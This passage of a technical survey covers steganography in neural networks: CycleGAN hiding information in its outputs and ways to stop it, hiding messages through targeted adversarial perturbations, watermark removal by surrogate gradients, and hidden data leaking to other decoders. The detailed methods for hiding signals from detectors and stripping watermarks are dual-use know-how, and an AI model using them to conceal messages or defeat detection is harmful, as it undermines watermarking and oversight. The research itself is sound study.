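Bashkirova and colleagues measure how much the round trip depends on invisible information. They replace every colour in the generated map with the nearest colour that real maps use, which removes faint variations, and then rebuild the picture from the altered map. If the error rises sharply, the first reconstruction relied on something other than the visible map. The error rose by 27.4 for the ordinary CycleGAN on video game scenes and by 21.8 on aerial photographs. This test and the test with added noise also indicated that two other translators,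 UNIT and a version of MUNIT with a cycle-consistency loss, hide information in their output.

### Destroying the signal during training

The most direct remedy is to damage the map before G receives it, so that a faint code no longer helps. Bashkirova and colleagues add random noise during training:

L = ‖G(F(x) + noise) − x‖₁.

If G amplifies a difference of one level into 100, it also amplifies noise of half a level into 50, so high sensitivity now harms the reconstruction more than it helps. Noise training reduced the rise in error from 27.4 to 9.2 on the video game scenes and from 21.8 to 12.3 on aerial photographs.

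Their second method, which adds no noise, trains another discriminator to tell the original picture from its reconstruction when shown both in random order. This lowered the figures to 11.4 and 7.5, but the network still hid some information, passing on road markings that the map of regions did not show. Both methods improved the translations only slightly. On the video game scenes, average accuracy across the classes rose from 22.6% to about 24%, compared with 40.4% for a network trained on matching pairs.

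Löhdefink and Fingscheidt (2022), in *Improving Performance of Semantic Segmentation CycleGANs by Noise Injection*, also tried rounding. Their first translator labels street scenes by giving each pixel a score for each of 20 classes. Rounding these scores to four levels before the second translator turned them back into an image raised the segmentation score, which measures overlap with the correct regions, from 39.4% to 45.1%. The best result with random noise was 42.1%. Rounding to two levels lowered the segmentation score to 7.7%.

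They assume that rounding prevented the hiding, but the evidence for this is indirect. Four levels in each of 20 channels can still hold up to 40 bits per pixel, more than the 24 bits in an ordinary colour image. The rebuilt pictures were also almost as accurate as before (25.3 dB against 25.4 dB). The result shows more clearly that labelling improved than that the hiding stopped.

A filter can remove fine patterns instead of masking them. Porav, Musat and Newman (2019), in *Reducing Steganography In Cycle-consistency GANs*, put a denoising network between the two translators. With the denoiser, CycleGAN turned daytime scenes into night scenes that were more useful for training another network than those from the standard CycleGAN, MUNIT or a third translator, DRIT.

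Utz and colleagues used a simpler filter based on the discrete cosine transform, which also underlies JPEG compression. The transform represents a picture as a sum of waves, from broad to very fine. They set the finest half of the waves to zero before translating the picture back into a drawing, but gave the discriminator the unfiltered picture. For each method, they generated microscope pictures, paired them with the drawings recovered from them, and trained a separate network on these pairs to find nuclei. If CycleGAN hides nuclei, the drawings contain nuclei that the pictures don't show, and the network learns from wrong examples.

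The table gives that network's F1 score on real microscope pictures. The score combines the share of the network's detections that are correct with the share of nuclei it finds. A detection counts as correct only if it overlaps enough with the true nucleus. Each figure is an average of three runs.

| Training method | Varied nuclei, 50% overlap | Varied nuclei, 75% overlap | Similar nuclei, 50% overlap | Similar nuclei, 75% overlap |
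|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CycleGAN | 68.6% | 43.3% | 92.1% | 77.3% |
| Added noise | 50.3% | 44.5% | 79.1% | 61.1% |
| Denoiser | 74.7% | 62.4% | 90.3% | 82.6% |
| Low-pass filter | 74.0% | 67.4% | 94.1% | 85.7% |

The filter helped most when the nuclei varied and accurate outlines mattered for the test. Noise removed the hidden signal in the example that Utz and colleagues examined, but training became unstable and some runs failed badly. The denoiser reduced the hiding but didn't eliminate it, possibly because the gradient passes through the denoiser on its way back to the first translator, so training can find patterns that survive the denoising. The low-pass filter has a similar limit, since it blocks only fine patterns. Utz and colleagues saw no hiding in the example with this filter, but the microscope pictures still did not match the original drawings. The recovered drawings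 did match the pictures, which was enough to train the other network.

### Giving the extra information its own channel

Chu and colleagues suggested a different approach, which they had not yet tested. The generated map could have a fourth channel besides red, green and blue, where F could store information that the map can't show. G would then depend less on amplifying faint patterns.

In *StegoGAN* (2024), Wu, Chen and colleagues built a similar system, but to stop translators from inventing things. If the real maps in the training data have place names, a translator learns to add names to its own maps, because the discriminator can more easily tell maps without names from real ones. An aerial photograph doesn't contain the names, so the translator makes them up.

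StegoGAN deals with the names when it turns a map into a photograph and back:

1. The first translator converts the map into a set of internal features, and a small extra network scores each from 0 to 1 according to how much it lacks a counterpart in photographs.
2. Only the part with a counterpart goes into the generated photograph.
3. The rest, such as the place names, goes directly to the translator that rebuilds the map.
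4. Weak noise on the photograph destroys anything still hidden there.

During training, the translator from photographs to maps also receives such leftover features from a real map, so it can satisfy the discriminator without inventing names. In normal use, it receives only the photograph and draws a map without names.

On French maps, StegoGAN got 74.8% of pixels within 5 levels of the correct colour, compared with 57.6% for CycleGAN. Wu and colleagues also trained the models to convert one type of brain scan into another, using data in which 60% of the target scans showed tumours. When the models converted scans of healthy people, CycleGAN produced false tumours in about 22 of every 10,000 pixels, and StegoGAN in about one. In a test with American-style road maps from Google, StegoGAN never added a false highway, even when 65% of the training maps contained a highway.

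The method has to be tuned for how readily the extra network treats a feature as having no counterpart. Any two collections of pictures differ in some respect if examined in enough detail, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that deciding which features have a counterpart is partly a matter of judgment.

Wu and colleagues put hidden signals to use in StegAnomaly, which translates healthy brain scans into a simpler kind of picture and back. Removing the fine patterns from that picture before translating it back makes the reconstruction fail where a scan contains something unusual, so the errors help to locate abnormal tissue.

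Many newer image generators, including Stable Diffusion, are diffusion models, which work by removing noise. Their usual training doesn't reward hiding an input in the output, because no second network has to recover the input. But some diffusion models for translation use cycle-consistency losses, which could recreate the conditions that led to hiding in CycleGAN. Wu and colleagues think their method could be adapted to such models, but they left that for later work.

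## Sending messages by targeted perturbation

CycleGAN's translators learned their hidden code during training, but two people who share a network can create one deliberately with an ordinary attack algorithm. The sender perturbs a picture until the network gives the output that encodes the message, and the receiver runs the same network on the picture to read it.

### One label per picture

Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Embedding*, did this with image classifiers:

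1. Treat the message as one long number and write it in base N, where N is the number of labels. Each digit then stands for a label.
2. For each digit, take a cover image and run targeted PGD until the classifier gives it the right label.
3. Send the pictures in order.
4. The receiver classifies them with the same network and turns the labels back into bits.

If the classifier has N labels, each picture carries log₂N bits, which is 3.3 bits for the ten labels of CIFAR-10 and just under 10 bits for a thousand labels. A 52-bit message therefore takes 16 CIFAR-10 pictures. In the researchers' tests, a message of 100 letters and digits took 154 pictures, and PGD reached the required label 99% of the time. At that rate, all 154 pictures would be correct only about a fifth of the time, but the sender also has the classifier and can check each picture and retry any that fail.

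A CIFAR-10 picture has 1,024 pixels, so 3.3 bits per picture is 0.003 bits per pixel, roughly a thousandth of what the lowest bits can hold. To fit more into each picture, Ghamizi and colleagues also encoded data in the order of the labels ranked below the top one. Suppose the classifier has 100 labels, each picture fixes the top three, and the message is 29, 23, 46, 52. The first picture makes the classifier rank label 29 first, 23 second and 46 third, and a second picture carries 52. The attack follows a weighted sum of the gradients for the chosen labels, with the largest weight on the first. A label can't hold two ranks in the same picture, so a repeated number needs a new picture.

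Ranking all ten CIFAR-10 labels would give log₂(10!) ≈ 21.8 bits, about seven times as much as one label. Ghamizi and colleagues report up to 10 bits per pixel. On images as small as CIFAR-10's, that rate requires a classifier with more than a thousand labels, since a full ranking of a thousand labels gives only 8.3 bits per pixel. The attack fails more often as it has to control more ranks.

The shared classifier works like a key because targeted perturbations transfer poorly to other classifiers. None of about a hundred others gave more than 37% of the intended labels. Poor transfer makes it harder to attack a closed model, but here it helps keep the message secret. The researchers also report recovering up to 100% of the message after JPEG compression. They published a version of the method in 2021 under the name "evasion attack steganography".

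### One output per bit

Kishore, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fixed Neural Network Steganography*, replaced the classifier with a network that has a separate output for every hidden bit. At 3 bits per pixel, a picture of 256 by 256 pixels holds

256 × 256 × 3 = 196,608 bits = 24,576 bytes,

or about four thousand words of English. An attack on a classifier has to produce one answer, while this one has to set almost 200,000 answers at once.

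Let mⱼ be the j-th bit of the message and Fⱼ the decoder's j-th output, a number between 0 and 1 that the receiver rounds to get the bit. The sender tries to

- minimise −Σⱼ [ mⱼ log Fⱼ(x + δ) + (1 − mⱼ) log(1 − Fⱼ(x + δ)) ] over δ,
- subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε,
- with every value of x + δ between 0 and 1.

The sum is the binary cross-entropy, which applies the usual classification loss to each bit separately. The receiver reads a bit correctly whenever its output for that bit is above 0.5 for a 1 or below 0.5 for a 0.

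The search uses L-BFGS, as Szegedy and colleagues did for the ostrich pictures:

1. Start from the cover image.
2. Take a fixed number of L-BFGS steps to reduce the loss, ignoring both limits.
3. Clip every change that exceeds ε.
4. Clip every colour value to the range from 0 to 1.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop after a set number of rounds.

The decoder's weights stay fixed and can even be random. An untrained network's outputs still depend on the pixels, and the gradient shows how to change the pixels to get the desired outputs. For example, a decoder might take two colour values, a and b, compute the totals 2a − b and a + 3b using random weights, and read a 1 for each total above zero. If the totals for the cover image are −0.1 and −0.2, raising a by 0.09 and b by 0.04 adds 0.14 to the first and 0.21 to the second, so both bits become 1. Raising b alone would increase the second total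 but reduce the first. In a real decoder each colour value affects many bits, so the sender has to search for a combination of changes that gives every bit its intended value.

Kishore and colleagues tried three versions:

- **FNNS-R** uses a random decoder. The sender and receiver share only its design and the random seed that produces its weights. If the picture turns out badly, the sender can try another seed.
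- **FNNS-D** takes its decoder from *SteganoGAN* (2019), an encoder and decoder that learned to hide data together. The search still starts from the cover image.
- **FNNS-DE** uses the same decoder but starts from a picture into which SteganoGAN's encoder has already written the message. This is faster, but the search has trouble undoing any damage that the encoder has done to the picture.

### How good is zero error?

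Kishore and colleagues report that the method reliably recovers every bit when hiding up to 3 bits per pixel. One wrong bit can make an encrypted message unreadable, so error-free recovery allows uses that a small error rate would rule out. In their example, a sender replaces the faces in a photograph with artificial ones and hides the encrypted originals in the same picture, so that only people with the key can restore them.

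Later tests came close to zero error but did not always reach it. On Div2k, a collection of scenic photographs, FNNS-D got 0.10% of bits wrong at 3 bits per pixel in *Learning Iterative Neural Optimizers for Image Steganography* (Chen, Kishore and Weinberger, 2023) and 0.07% in *Securing Fixed Neural Network Steganography* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2023). For a 256-by-256 picture, 0.10% is about 200 wrong bits.

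The distortion was also large. At 3 bits per pixel on Div2k, Chen and colleagues measured a PSNR of 22.9 dB, which corresponds to a root-mean-square change of 18 levels. Writing into the lowest bits stores the same amount of data without errors at 51 dB, but it is easy to detect. Older methods designed to be harder to detect could hide only about 0.5 bits per pixel. With a perturbation, the sender can add terms to the loss, such as a penalty when a detection network classifies the picture as altered.

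At 4 bits per pixel, FNNS-D's error rose to 5.5% on Div2k and 13.7% on everyday photographs from the COCO collection. The images had room for more data. Each of a pixel's three colour values may move by up to 8 levels either way, so it can take 17 values, which is enough for 4 bits, or 12 bits per pixel. Chen and colleagues attribute the errors to the search, which tends to get stuck at solutions that no small step improves.

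### Training the encoder too

A sender can avoid the search by training an encoder network to write the message in a single pass. In *Hiding Images in Plain Sight* (2017), Baluja trained an encoder and a decoder together to hide one colour picture inside another of the same size. The hidden picture is nominally 24 bits per pixel, but the receiver gets only an approximate copy, and the networks exploit regularities in natural pictures that an encrypted file lacks.

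Zhu, Kaplan and colleagues (2018), in *HiDDeN*, started explicitly from adversarial examples. If a faint pattern can make a network see the wrong object, they reasoned, a network should also be able to read useful information from one. Their training reduces

message error + λ₁ · (difference from the cover) + λ₂ · (how easily a third network detects the message),

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of each penalty. Because the encoder and decoder share the message error, the decoder can become more sensitive to the encoder's marks, much as CycleGAN's second translator apparently did. HiDDeN hid 52 bits in each block of 16 by 16 grey pixels, about 0.2 bits per pixel, and got fewer than one bit in 100,000 wrong.

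SteganoGAN accepts arbitrary data and can hide much more, but its error rate is much higher. On Div2k, Chen and colleagues found that 13.7% of bits were wrong when it hid 3 bits per pixel. An error-correcting code can correct these errors, but its redundant bits take up space. If the errors are independent, even the best possible code would leave room for only about 1.3 bits of message per pixel.

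Chen and colleagues combined training with search in LISO, a system whose network learns how to take the search steps. At each step, the network receives the cover image, the current perturbation and the gradient of the loss, and outputs the next perturbation. It also keeps a memory of earlier steps. The network trains together with the decoder and a critic that penalises unnatural pictures. On Div2k, LISO needed 6 to 11 steps on average, and a few rounds of ordinary L-BFGS then removed the remaining errors.

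In the table, the figures without compression for SteganoGAN, FNNS-D and LISO come from Chen and colleagues' tests on Div2k. The last column covers lower-capacity versions that their designers adapted to survive JPEG compression. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

| Method | What is trained | Hidden data | Wrong bits | PSNR | Wrong bits after JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baluja | Encoder and decoder | A picture of the same size | Approximate copy | – | – |
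| Zhu and colleagues (HiDDeN) | Encoder and decoder | 0.2 bits per pixel | Under 0.001% | – | At least 10% at 0.2 bits per pixel |
| *SteganoGAN* | Encoder and decoder | 3 bits per pixel | 13.7% | 21.4 dB | – |
| Kishore and colleagues (FNNS-D) | Decoder only | 3 bits per pixel | 0.10% | 22.9 dB | 32% at 1 bit per pixel |
| Chen and colleagues (LISO with L-BFGS) | Search network and decoder | 3 bits per pixel | 0% | 29.6 dB | 0.06% at 1 bit per pixel |

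The gap widened at 4 bits per pixel, where SteganoGAN got 22.9% of bits wrong, FNNS-D got 5.5% wrong, and LISO with L-BFGS got about one in ten million wrong. This supports the view that the earlier search was the obstacle, not the picture's capacity. But LISO sometimes distorted pictures more than FNNS-D. With no errors from either method at 1 bit per pixel on COCO, FNNS-D reached 37.9 dB and LISO with L-BFGS reached 33.4 dB, where higher means less distortion.

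SteganoGAN takes less than a tenth of a second per picture because it doesn't search. At 3 bits per pixel, FNNS-D took 44 seconds and FNNS-R 157 seconds on the same graphics card. LISO took 0.3 seconds alone and 6.6 seconds with L-BFGS.

### Surviving compression

JPEG compression discards faint, fine detail, where these methods put most of their data. Chen and colleagues say that general-purpose methods get about half of the bits wrong after compression, which is no better than guessing. A message can survive if the sender allows for compression while writing it, but JPEG's rounding step has no usable gradient.

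HiDDeN replaced JPEG during training with a simpler operation that removes the highest frequencies in each block of the image. This raised the share of bits recovered correctly after real JPEG compression from 50% to 85%. This version hid only 30 bits in a 128 by 128 pixel image, less than a hundredth of the density in the table. The PSNR of the brightness channel also fell, from 44.6 dB without any protection to about 30 dB.

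Chen and colleagues instead used the same shortcut as the attack adapted to printers and cameras. They ran real JPEG compression but ignored it when computing the gradient. Their low error in the table came with a PSNR of 19.7 dB, a root-mean-square change of 26 levels. They describe the result as slight pixelation.

### Adding a key

With a fixed decoder, anyone who has the network can read the message, and if the network is public, that could be anybody. Encrypting the message first would prevent this, but only if the receiver recovers every bit.

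Luo and colleagues built a key into the perturbation. The key generates an array of random numbers between −1 and 1, one for each colour value, and the receiver adds this array to the picture before running the decoder. The sender therefore looks for a perturbation that gives the right message only after this addition, by minimising

40 · distortion + 5 · L(right key) − 0.05 · L(no key) − 0.05 · L(wrong keys),

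where L is the binary cross-entropy between the decoded bits and the message. The minus signs reward mistakes by people without the key. Making every bit wrong would be useless, since an eavesdropper could simply flip them all. The ideal is 50%, the error rate of pure guessing.

In the tests, wrong keys gave error rates between 18% and 35%, so the protection is only partial. It was weakest on COCO at 3 bits per pixel, where decoding without a key got 13.6% of the bits wrong. SteganoGAN's intended receiver did only slightly better on the same collection, with 11.1% wrong. If the secret is ordinary text with 8 bits per character and the errors are independent, an eavesdropper with a 13.6% error rate would read about 31% of the characters correctly.

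Luo and colleagues improved the pictures by penalizing changes more heavily in smooth areas, where people notice them more easily, than in textured ones. On Div2k at 1 bit per pixel, this raised the PSNR from 26.0 to 33.9 dB. But at 3 bits per pixel, the receiver with the right key got 1.87% of bits wrong, compared with 0.07% for the method without a key.

Luo and colleagues also used two public networks for removing noise from photographs as decoders. Neither was designed to read messages, and having one on a computer is hardly suspicious. With one of them, hiding 1 bit per pixel by the older method ruined the picture (13.6 dB). The new method reached 31.8 dB, but the receiver got 3% of the bits wrong.

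### Subtracting the cover

In the example with two colour values, the sender first had to overcome totals of −0.1 and −0.2 that came from the cover image. If the decoder received only the perturbation, both totals would start at zero, and any increase in *a* would turn both bits into 1.

*Cover-separable Fixed Neural Network Steganography via Deep Generative Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a method in which the sender and receiver can agree on a random seed instead of exchanging the cover image. This works because an image generator always produces the same picture from the same seed.

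1. The sender generates the cover C from the shared seed.
2. The sender searches for a small δ that makes a random decoder D output the secret picture S, by minimising ‖δ‖₂ + β · ‖D(δ) − S‖₂, with an extra penalty if detection networks recognise C + δ.
3. The sender transmits C + δ.
4. The receiver generates C again, subtracts it, and runs the decoder on what remains.

The researchers used the tanh substitution from Carlini and Wagner's attack to keep all values in range. They hid 3,000 photographs of 256 by 256 pixels in generated pictures of 512 by 512 pixels. The stego images had a PSNR of about 42 dB, compared with 22 dB for Kishore and colleagues' method and 23 to 24 dB for Luo and colleagues'. The root-mean-square change was about two levels, compared with 16 to 20 for the other two methods.

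A secret picture with a quarter as many pixels as the cover amounts to 24/4 = 6 bits per cover pixel. This isn't comparable with the 3 bits per pixel of the earlier methods, because the receiver gets back an approximate picture (33 to 37 dB), not exact bits. At 33 dB the typical error is about 6 levels per colour value, which would corrupt an encrypted file.

One perturbation can also carry a different picture for each of several receivers. Each receiver has a decoder with its own random weights, and the sender looks for a single δ that makes every decoder produce the picture meant for its receiver. With two secret pictures, the PSNR was 40.2 dB for the stego images and 31.4 dB for the recovered pictures. With four, it fell to 34.5 dB and 25.0 dB.

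Subtraction also has drawbacks. Both sides need the same generator, and the receiver takes about 12 seconds to recreate the cover, whereas the older decoders take a fraction of a second. The smaller perturbation is also easier to destroy. After mild JPEG compression, the quality of the recovered pictures fell to 12.2 dB, worse than with either older method. Allowing for compression during the search and hiding a quarter as much data raised this to 29.2 dB, but lowered the quality of the stego images to 24.8 dB.

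A change in contrast also causes errors. If contrast falls by a tenth around mid-grey, a cover value of 200 becomes about 193. Subtracting the original cover then leaves an error of about 7 levels, more than three times the typical size of the unprotected perturbation.

### Work since 2025

In *RFNNS*, Cheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) keep the generated cover but change only its most textured parts. They divide the cover into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, compare each pixel with its eight neighbours, and use only the blocks where the resulting patterns vary most. They also simulate compression, noise or a change in contrast at every step of the search, while Li and colleagues did so at every second step.

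The table gives the PSNR of the recovered secret pictures in Cheng and colleagues' tests.

| Treatment of the stego image | Hidden data | Li and colleagues | Cheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 bits per pixel | 35.3 dB | 34.1 dB |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 1.5 bits per pixel | 28.4 dB | 29.3 dB |
| Contrast reduced by a tenth | 1.5 bits per pixel | 17.4 dB | 34.6 dB |
| None | 6 bits per pixel | 34.6 dB | 31.1 dB |
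| JPEG, quality 90 | 6 bits per pixel | 19.5 dB | 23.6 dB |
| Contrast reduced by a tenth | 6 bits per pixel | 16.8 dB | 32.8 dB |

The new method almost eliminated the damage from contrast changes but helped much less against JPEG. It also made the recovered pictures slightly worse when the stego image was not altered, because fewer blocks had to carry the same data. Making the message robust still lowers the quality of the stego image. At 1.5 bits per pixel, its PSNR was 41.5 dB without protection and 26.0 dB when the search allowed for JPEG at quality 90.

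Other papers extend the approach beyond altered photographs. *FGAS* (2025) uses a fixed decoder and adversarial perturbations to hide data in recordings of speech and music. *Robust Provably Secure Image Steganography via Latent Iterative Optimization* (2026) optimises the latent codes of image generators step by step.

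## What adversarial perturbations and hidden messages share, and where they differ

A targeted attack and a hidden message can be written as the same problem. Given a picture x, a network M and a chosen output v, find the perturbation δ that

- makes ‖δ‖ as small as possible,
- subject to M(x + δ) = v,
- with every value of x + δ still in the permitted range.

For the ostrich pictures, M was AlexNet and v was a label. When two people hide data with a fixed network, M is their decoder and v is the message. Sometimes M(x + δ) only has to come close to v, as when an attack matches the embedding of a target picture. In that case, a penalty on the distance between M(x + δ) and v replaces the second line.

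What varies is who controls M, how much v specifies, and who must not notice δ.

| Task | Who controls M | What v specifies | Who must not notice δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted attack on a classifier | The victim | One of 1,000 labels, about 10 bits | People |
| Attack on a vision-language model | The victim | A sentence, or the embedding of a picture | People |
| Message in a fixed network | Sender and receiver | Up to 3 bits per pixel | People and steganalysis |
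| CycleGAN's hidden code | Nobody; M trains along with the encoder | A whole photograph | The discriminator |
| Removal of a watermark | The watermark's owner | One bit, "no watermark" | People |

### Classifiers and watermark detectors

A watermark detector is a classifier with two labels, because it decides whether a picture carries a particular hidden mark. Removing the watermark means changing the picture so that it crosses the boundary between the labels. In *Forgotten Siblings*, Quiring, Arp and Rieck (2018) wrote watermark removal and classifier evasion as optimisation problems and found them equivalent. Researchers in the two fields had been inventing similar attacks and defences without noticing the overlap.

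Watermark researchers had put more work into the case where the attacker gets only yes-or-no answers. Their Blind Newton Sensitivity Attack finds a point on the detector's decision boundary, makes tiny changes to that point, and uses the answers to work out the boundary's slope and curvature. The attack also works on a classifier without modification.

Quiring and colleagues also went the other way and used a surrogate model against Broken Arrows, a watermarking scheme from a public hacking contest:

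1. Collect 20,000 pictures with the watermark and 20,000 without it.
2. Train a small network to tell them apart from their fine detail, where this scheme puts its mark.
3. Follow the network's gradient until it confidently reports no watermark, with a penalty on size like the one Szegedy and colleagues used.
4. Check the result with the real detector, and continue if the mark is still there.

The attack removed the watermark from all 250 test pictures, with an average PSNR of 39.4 dB, or a change of about 3 levels per pixel. Random noise did much worse. But the attacker needs a large collection of marked and unmarked pictures, and people who had studied Broken Arrows by hand removed its mark with less distortion.

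The equivalence is limited because a classifier's boundary has to fit its training data, while the designer of a watermark can put the boundary almost anywhere. An attacker with white-box access to a classifier must also still search for a perturbation, but one who knows the watermark can remove it without searching, and can forge it too.

### One pattern for any cover

Universal perturbations have a counterpart in steganography. In 2020 Zhang, Benz and colleagues, in *UDH*, trained an encoder H that receives only the secret picture s, and a decoder R that receives the stego image. Training reduces

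‖H(s)‖ + 0.75 · ‖R(x + H(s)) − s‖.

The encoder never receives the cover x, so the sender can add the same pattern H(s) to any photograph. In tests on 128 by 128 pixel pictures, the pattern changed the cover by 2.35 levels on average, and the recovered secret differed from the original by an average of 3.56 levels. For a similar pair of networks whose encoder did receive the cover, the cover changed by 2.68 levels and the secret by 3.50, so adapting to the cover hardly helped for ordinary photographs.

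The decoder's success is surprising because the cover is far stronger than the pattern and acts as noise for the decoder. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Through the Lens of Deep Steganography* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021), from the same group, examines this puzzle. Universal attacks raise it too, since x + δ looks like x to a person, but the model's output M(x + δ) is closer to M(δ), the output for the perturbation alone, than to M(x).

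The attack followed the average gradient over batches of photographs, whereas Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had used DeepFool. The perturbation was limited to 10 levels. With "red panda" as the target label, a single perturbation caused new photographs to be labelled "red panda" 68.9% of the time on GoogLeNet, 73.8% on AlexNet, 74.0% on ResNet-152, 78.7% on VGG19 and 81.6% on VGG16. The success rate was between 86% and 94% when any wrong label counted.

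### Why the patterns are fine

Zhang and colleagues explain both results in terms of frequency. A Fourier transform splits a picture into waves, much as the cosine transform in JPEG does. Broad waves (low frequencies) make up most of a natural photograph, while fine texture and sharp edges need high frequencies. The patterns that hide pictures are mostly fine, repetitive texture.

A small experiment suggests that the encoder must both make the secret picture faint and move it to where the cover has little content of its own. The researchers replaced the encoder with a rule that divides the secret picture by ten, and trained only the decoder. The decoder could scale the faint picture back up when there was no cover, but failed once they added one. When the cover was random noise, which has plenty of fine detail, the average error in the recovered picture rose from about 3.5 levels to 98.

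To put a number on fineness, they used the entropy of the Fourier transform,

E = −Σ P(zᵢⱼ) log P(zᵢⱼ),

where zᵢⱼ is the strength of one wave and P its probability. Entropy is low when a few waves hold nearly all the energy and rises as the energy spreads out. It doesn't record which waves are strong, and shuffling them would leave E unchanged. It works as a measure of frequency only because natural pictures start with their energy in the broad waves.

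Classifiers respond strongly to fine detail as well. The researchers combined the broad, low-frequency part of one photograph with the fine, high-frequency part of another. To a person, the result looks like the first photograph. VGG19 named the right object 23.1% of the time when given only the fine part, and 16.1% when given only the broad part. When given the combination, it named the object from the fine part 16.0% of the time and the one from the broad part 0.9% of the time. A universal perturbation made of fine texture has the same advantage over the photograph it is added to.

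The "red panda" attack also worked better on some classes than others. It succeeded on only about 40% of pictures from the most resistant classes, which tend to have fine repeating patterns, such as a peacock's feathers. It succeeded on every picture from the least resistant classes, such as plain white washbasins.

Zhang and colleagues then ranked all 1,000 classes by attack success, by how accurately the decoder recovered hidden pictures, and by entropy. The cosine similarities between the rankings were 0.68 to 0.77, and the researchers take this as strong evidence that frequency links the two tasks. But two unrelated rankings of 1,000 items, numbered from 1, have a cosine similarity of about 0.75. The figures support a link only if the researchers subtracted the average rank before computing the similarities.

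### Must a universal perturbation be fine?

Smoothing the perturbations made them much less effective. Removing their low frequencies instead reduced their success rate only slightly. On VGG19, it fell from 94.4% to 90.1%, and the perturbation became harder to see. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a universal perturbation that works on most images is "strictly" a high-frequency phenomenon.

This seems to contradict *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019), which concluded that adversarial examples are not strictly a high-frequency phenomenon. Yin and colleagues ran PGD on every picture in a test set. The perturbations contained more fine detail than natural pictures when the network was an ordinary one, but were mostly broad patterns, much like natural pictures, when it had been trained on adversarial examples. The ordinary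 network was also sensitive to noise at nearly every frequency, so they expected that an attacker who searched only among broad patterns would easily find errors too.

Zhang and colleagues reply that the earlier work is mainly about perturbations computed for one picture at a time. Their measurements in VGG19 support the distinction. When δ was universal, the activity for x + δ in the later layers had a cosine similarity of around 0.75 with the activity for δ alone. When δ was made for one picture, the similarity stayed near 0 in every layer. A perturbation made for one picture works together with that picture, whereas a universal one has to overpower any picture it is added to.

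The reply removes the contradiction, but "strictly" still seems too strong. Yin and colleagues also added single waves to ImageNet photographs, testing only the broader part of the spectrum. An ordinary classifier was highly sensitive to all but the very broadest waves, and some cut its accuracy to below 30%. These waves were stronger than a 10-level limit allows, so a universal perturbation may need to be fine when it also has to be faint.

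Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo found in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) that a model's data, training method and architecture also affect which frequencies it is most sensitive to. *Universal, transferable and targeted adversarial attacks* (2019) reports that broad targeted perturbations transfer better than fine ones. Its method learns a rule that gives each picture its own perturbation, so this result isn't a counterexample.

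### A perturbation with two jobs

If fooling a classifier and carrying a picture both depend on fine texture, one pattern might do both. Zhang and colleagues trained the encoder and decoder with an extra term that rewards the classifier's mistakes:

‖δ‖ + 0.75 · ‖s′ − s‖ − 0.001 · J(θ, x + δ, y),

where s′ is the recovered secret and y the correct label. With changes of up to 10 levels, the patterns fooled five classifiers on 85.0% to 95.8% of photographs. In one example, a military uniform became a "spider web" and the decoder still recovered the hidden picture.

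The hidden pictures were recovered less accurately, with average errors of 8.9 to 14.2 levels instead of about 3.5. The attack was also untargeted, so nobody chose the label "spider web". Targeting a chosen label is harder and would require +J(θ, x + δ, t) as the formula's last term. The researchers did not test this in combination with a hidden picture.

### Reading secrets meant for another network

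Transfer for hidden pictures would mean that a decoder could recover a secret encoded for a different decoder. *UDH* offers an early hint of this. When stego images from one kind of encoder were fed to the other kind's decoder, the shapes of some hidden objects were still visible.

In *Your Secrets Are Showing* (2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues tested the idea on a large scale. They trained HiNet, a hiding model, in the usual way and kept only its decoder. Then they applied the decoder to stego images from ten other models, none of which were used in its training. The recovered pictures were murky and still showed traces of the cover, but people could often tell what the secret was.

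To measure this, they used a vision model to find the closest match to each recovered picture among all the secret pictures in the test. The table shows how often the closest match was the correct picture, using photographs from COCO. The last column gives the best result from three versions of the decoder. One of the two extra versions was trained on covers with stronger texture and secrets with weaker texture. The other was trained the same way, but with more weight on preserving the cover's low frequencies.

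| Model that hid the picture | Ordinary HiNet decoder | Best of three versions |
|---|---|---|
| Ectformer | 64.6% | 74.5% |
| URSMamba | 35.2% | 96.6% |
| EFCA-DIH | 31.0% | 70.0% |
| UDH | 23.3% | 23.3% |
| LiDiNet | 8.2% | 9.6% |
| StegMamba | 6.7% | 29.9% |
| StegTransX | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| StegFlow | 3.4% | 25.6% |
| StegFormer | 0.7% | 13.8% |
| Baluja's method | 0.6% | 2.1% |

Guessing would succeed far less than 1% of the time, so even the 3.4% success rate for StegFlow shows that some information leaks, though the rate is too low for reliable spying. No single version was best for every model.

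Other models' decoders show the same effect as HiNet's. When Liu and colleagues tested each of them, average success ranged from 0.6% to 35.7%. The leak also affects AIRPNet, which hides private photographs so that a service can sharpen or repair them without exposing them. The HiNet decoder identified 17% of AIRPNet's hidden photographs, and the best version identified 45%.

Most of the 11 models hide their data in medium and fine waves, and stego images from different models activated many of the same channels inside HiNet's decoder. The overlap remained after the researchers scrambled the positions of the hidden patterns but kept the strength of each wave. They suggest that encoders trained in similar ways learn similar codes, but they leave the exact mechanism open. The codes are probably also easy to recognise because they are local. In *UDH*, changing one pixel of the secret changed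 only the nearby part of the pattern, so an outline in the secret stays in place in the pattern.

### How far the parallel with transfer goes

In both cases, someone makes δ so that one network outputs v, and a different network then outputs something close to v. How well this transfer works varies in both cases. According to *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022), a universal perturbation made for VGG-16 changed at least 56% of labels on each of five other classifiers. Chosen labels transfer less well, as Ghamizi and colleagues found when they used labels to carry messages. Ilyas and colleagues attribute the transfer of perturbations to features that networks learn from similar data, and Liu and colleagues similarly attribute the leak of hidden data to tendencies that hiding models acquire from similar training.

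But reading a secret this way requires much less precision. The pictures that HiNet's ordinary decoder recovered from COCO had a PSNR of 9 to 15 dB, which means typical errors of about 50 to 90 levels. That is accurate enough to recognise a cat, but not to recover a file. Someone attacking a closed classifier can also improve δ by computing it on several surrogates, while an eavesdropper cannot change δ and can only try other decoders.

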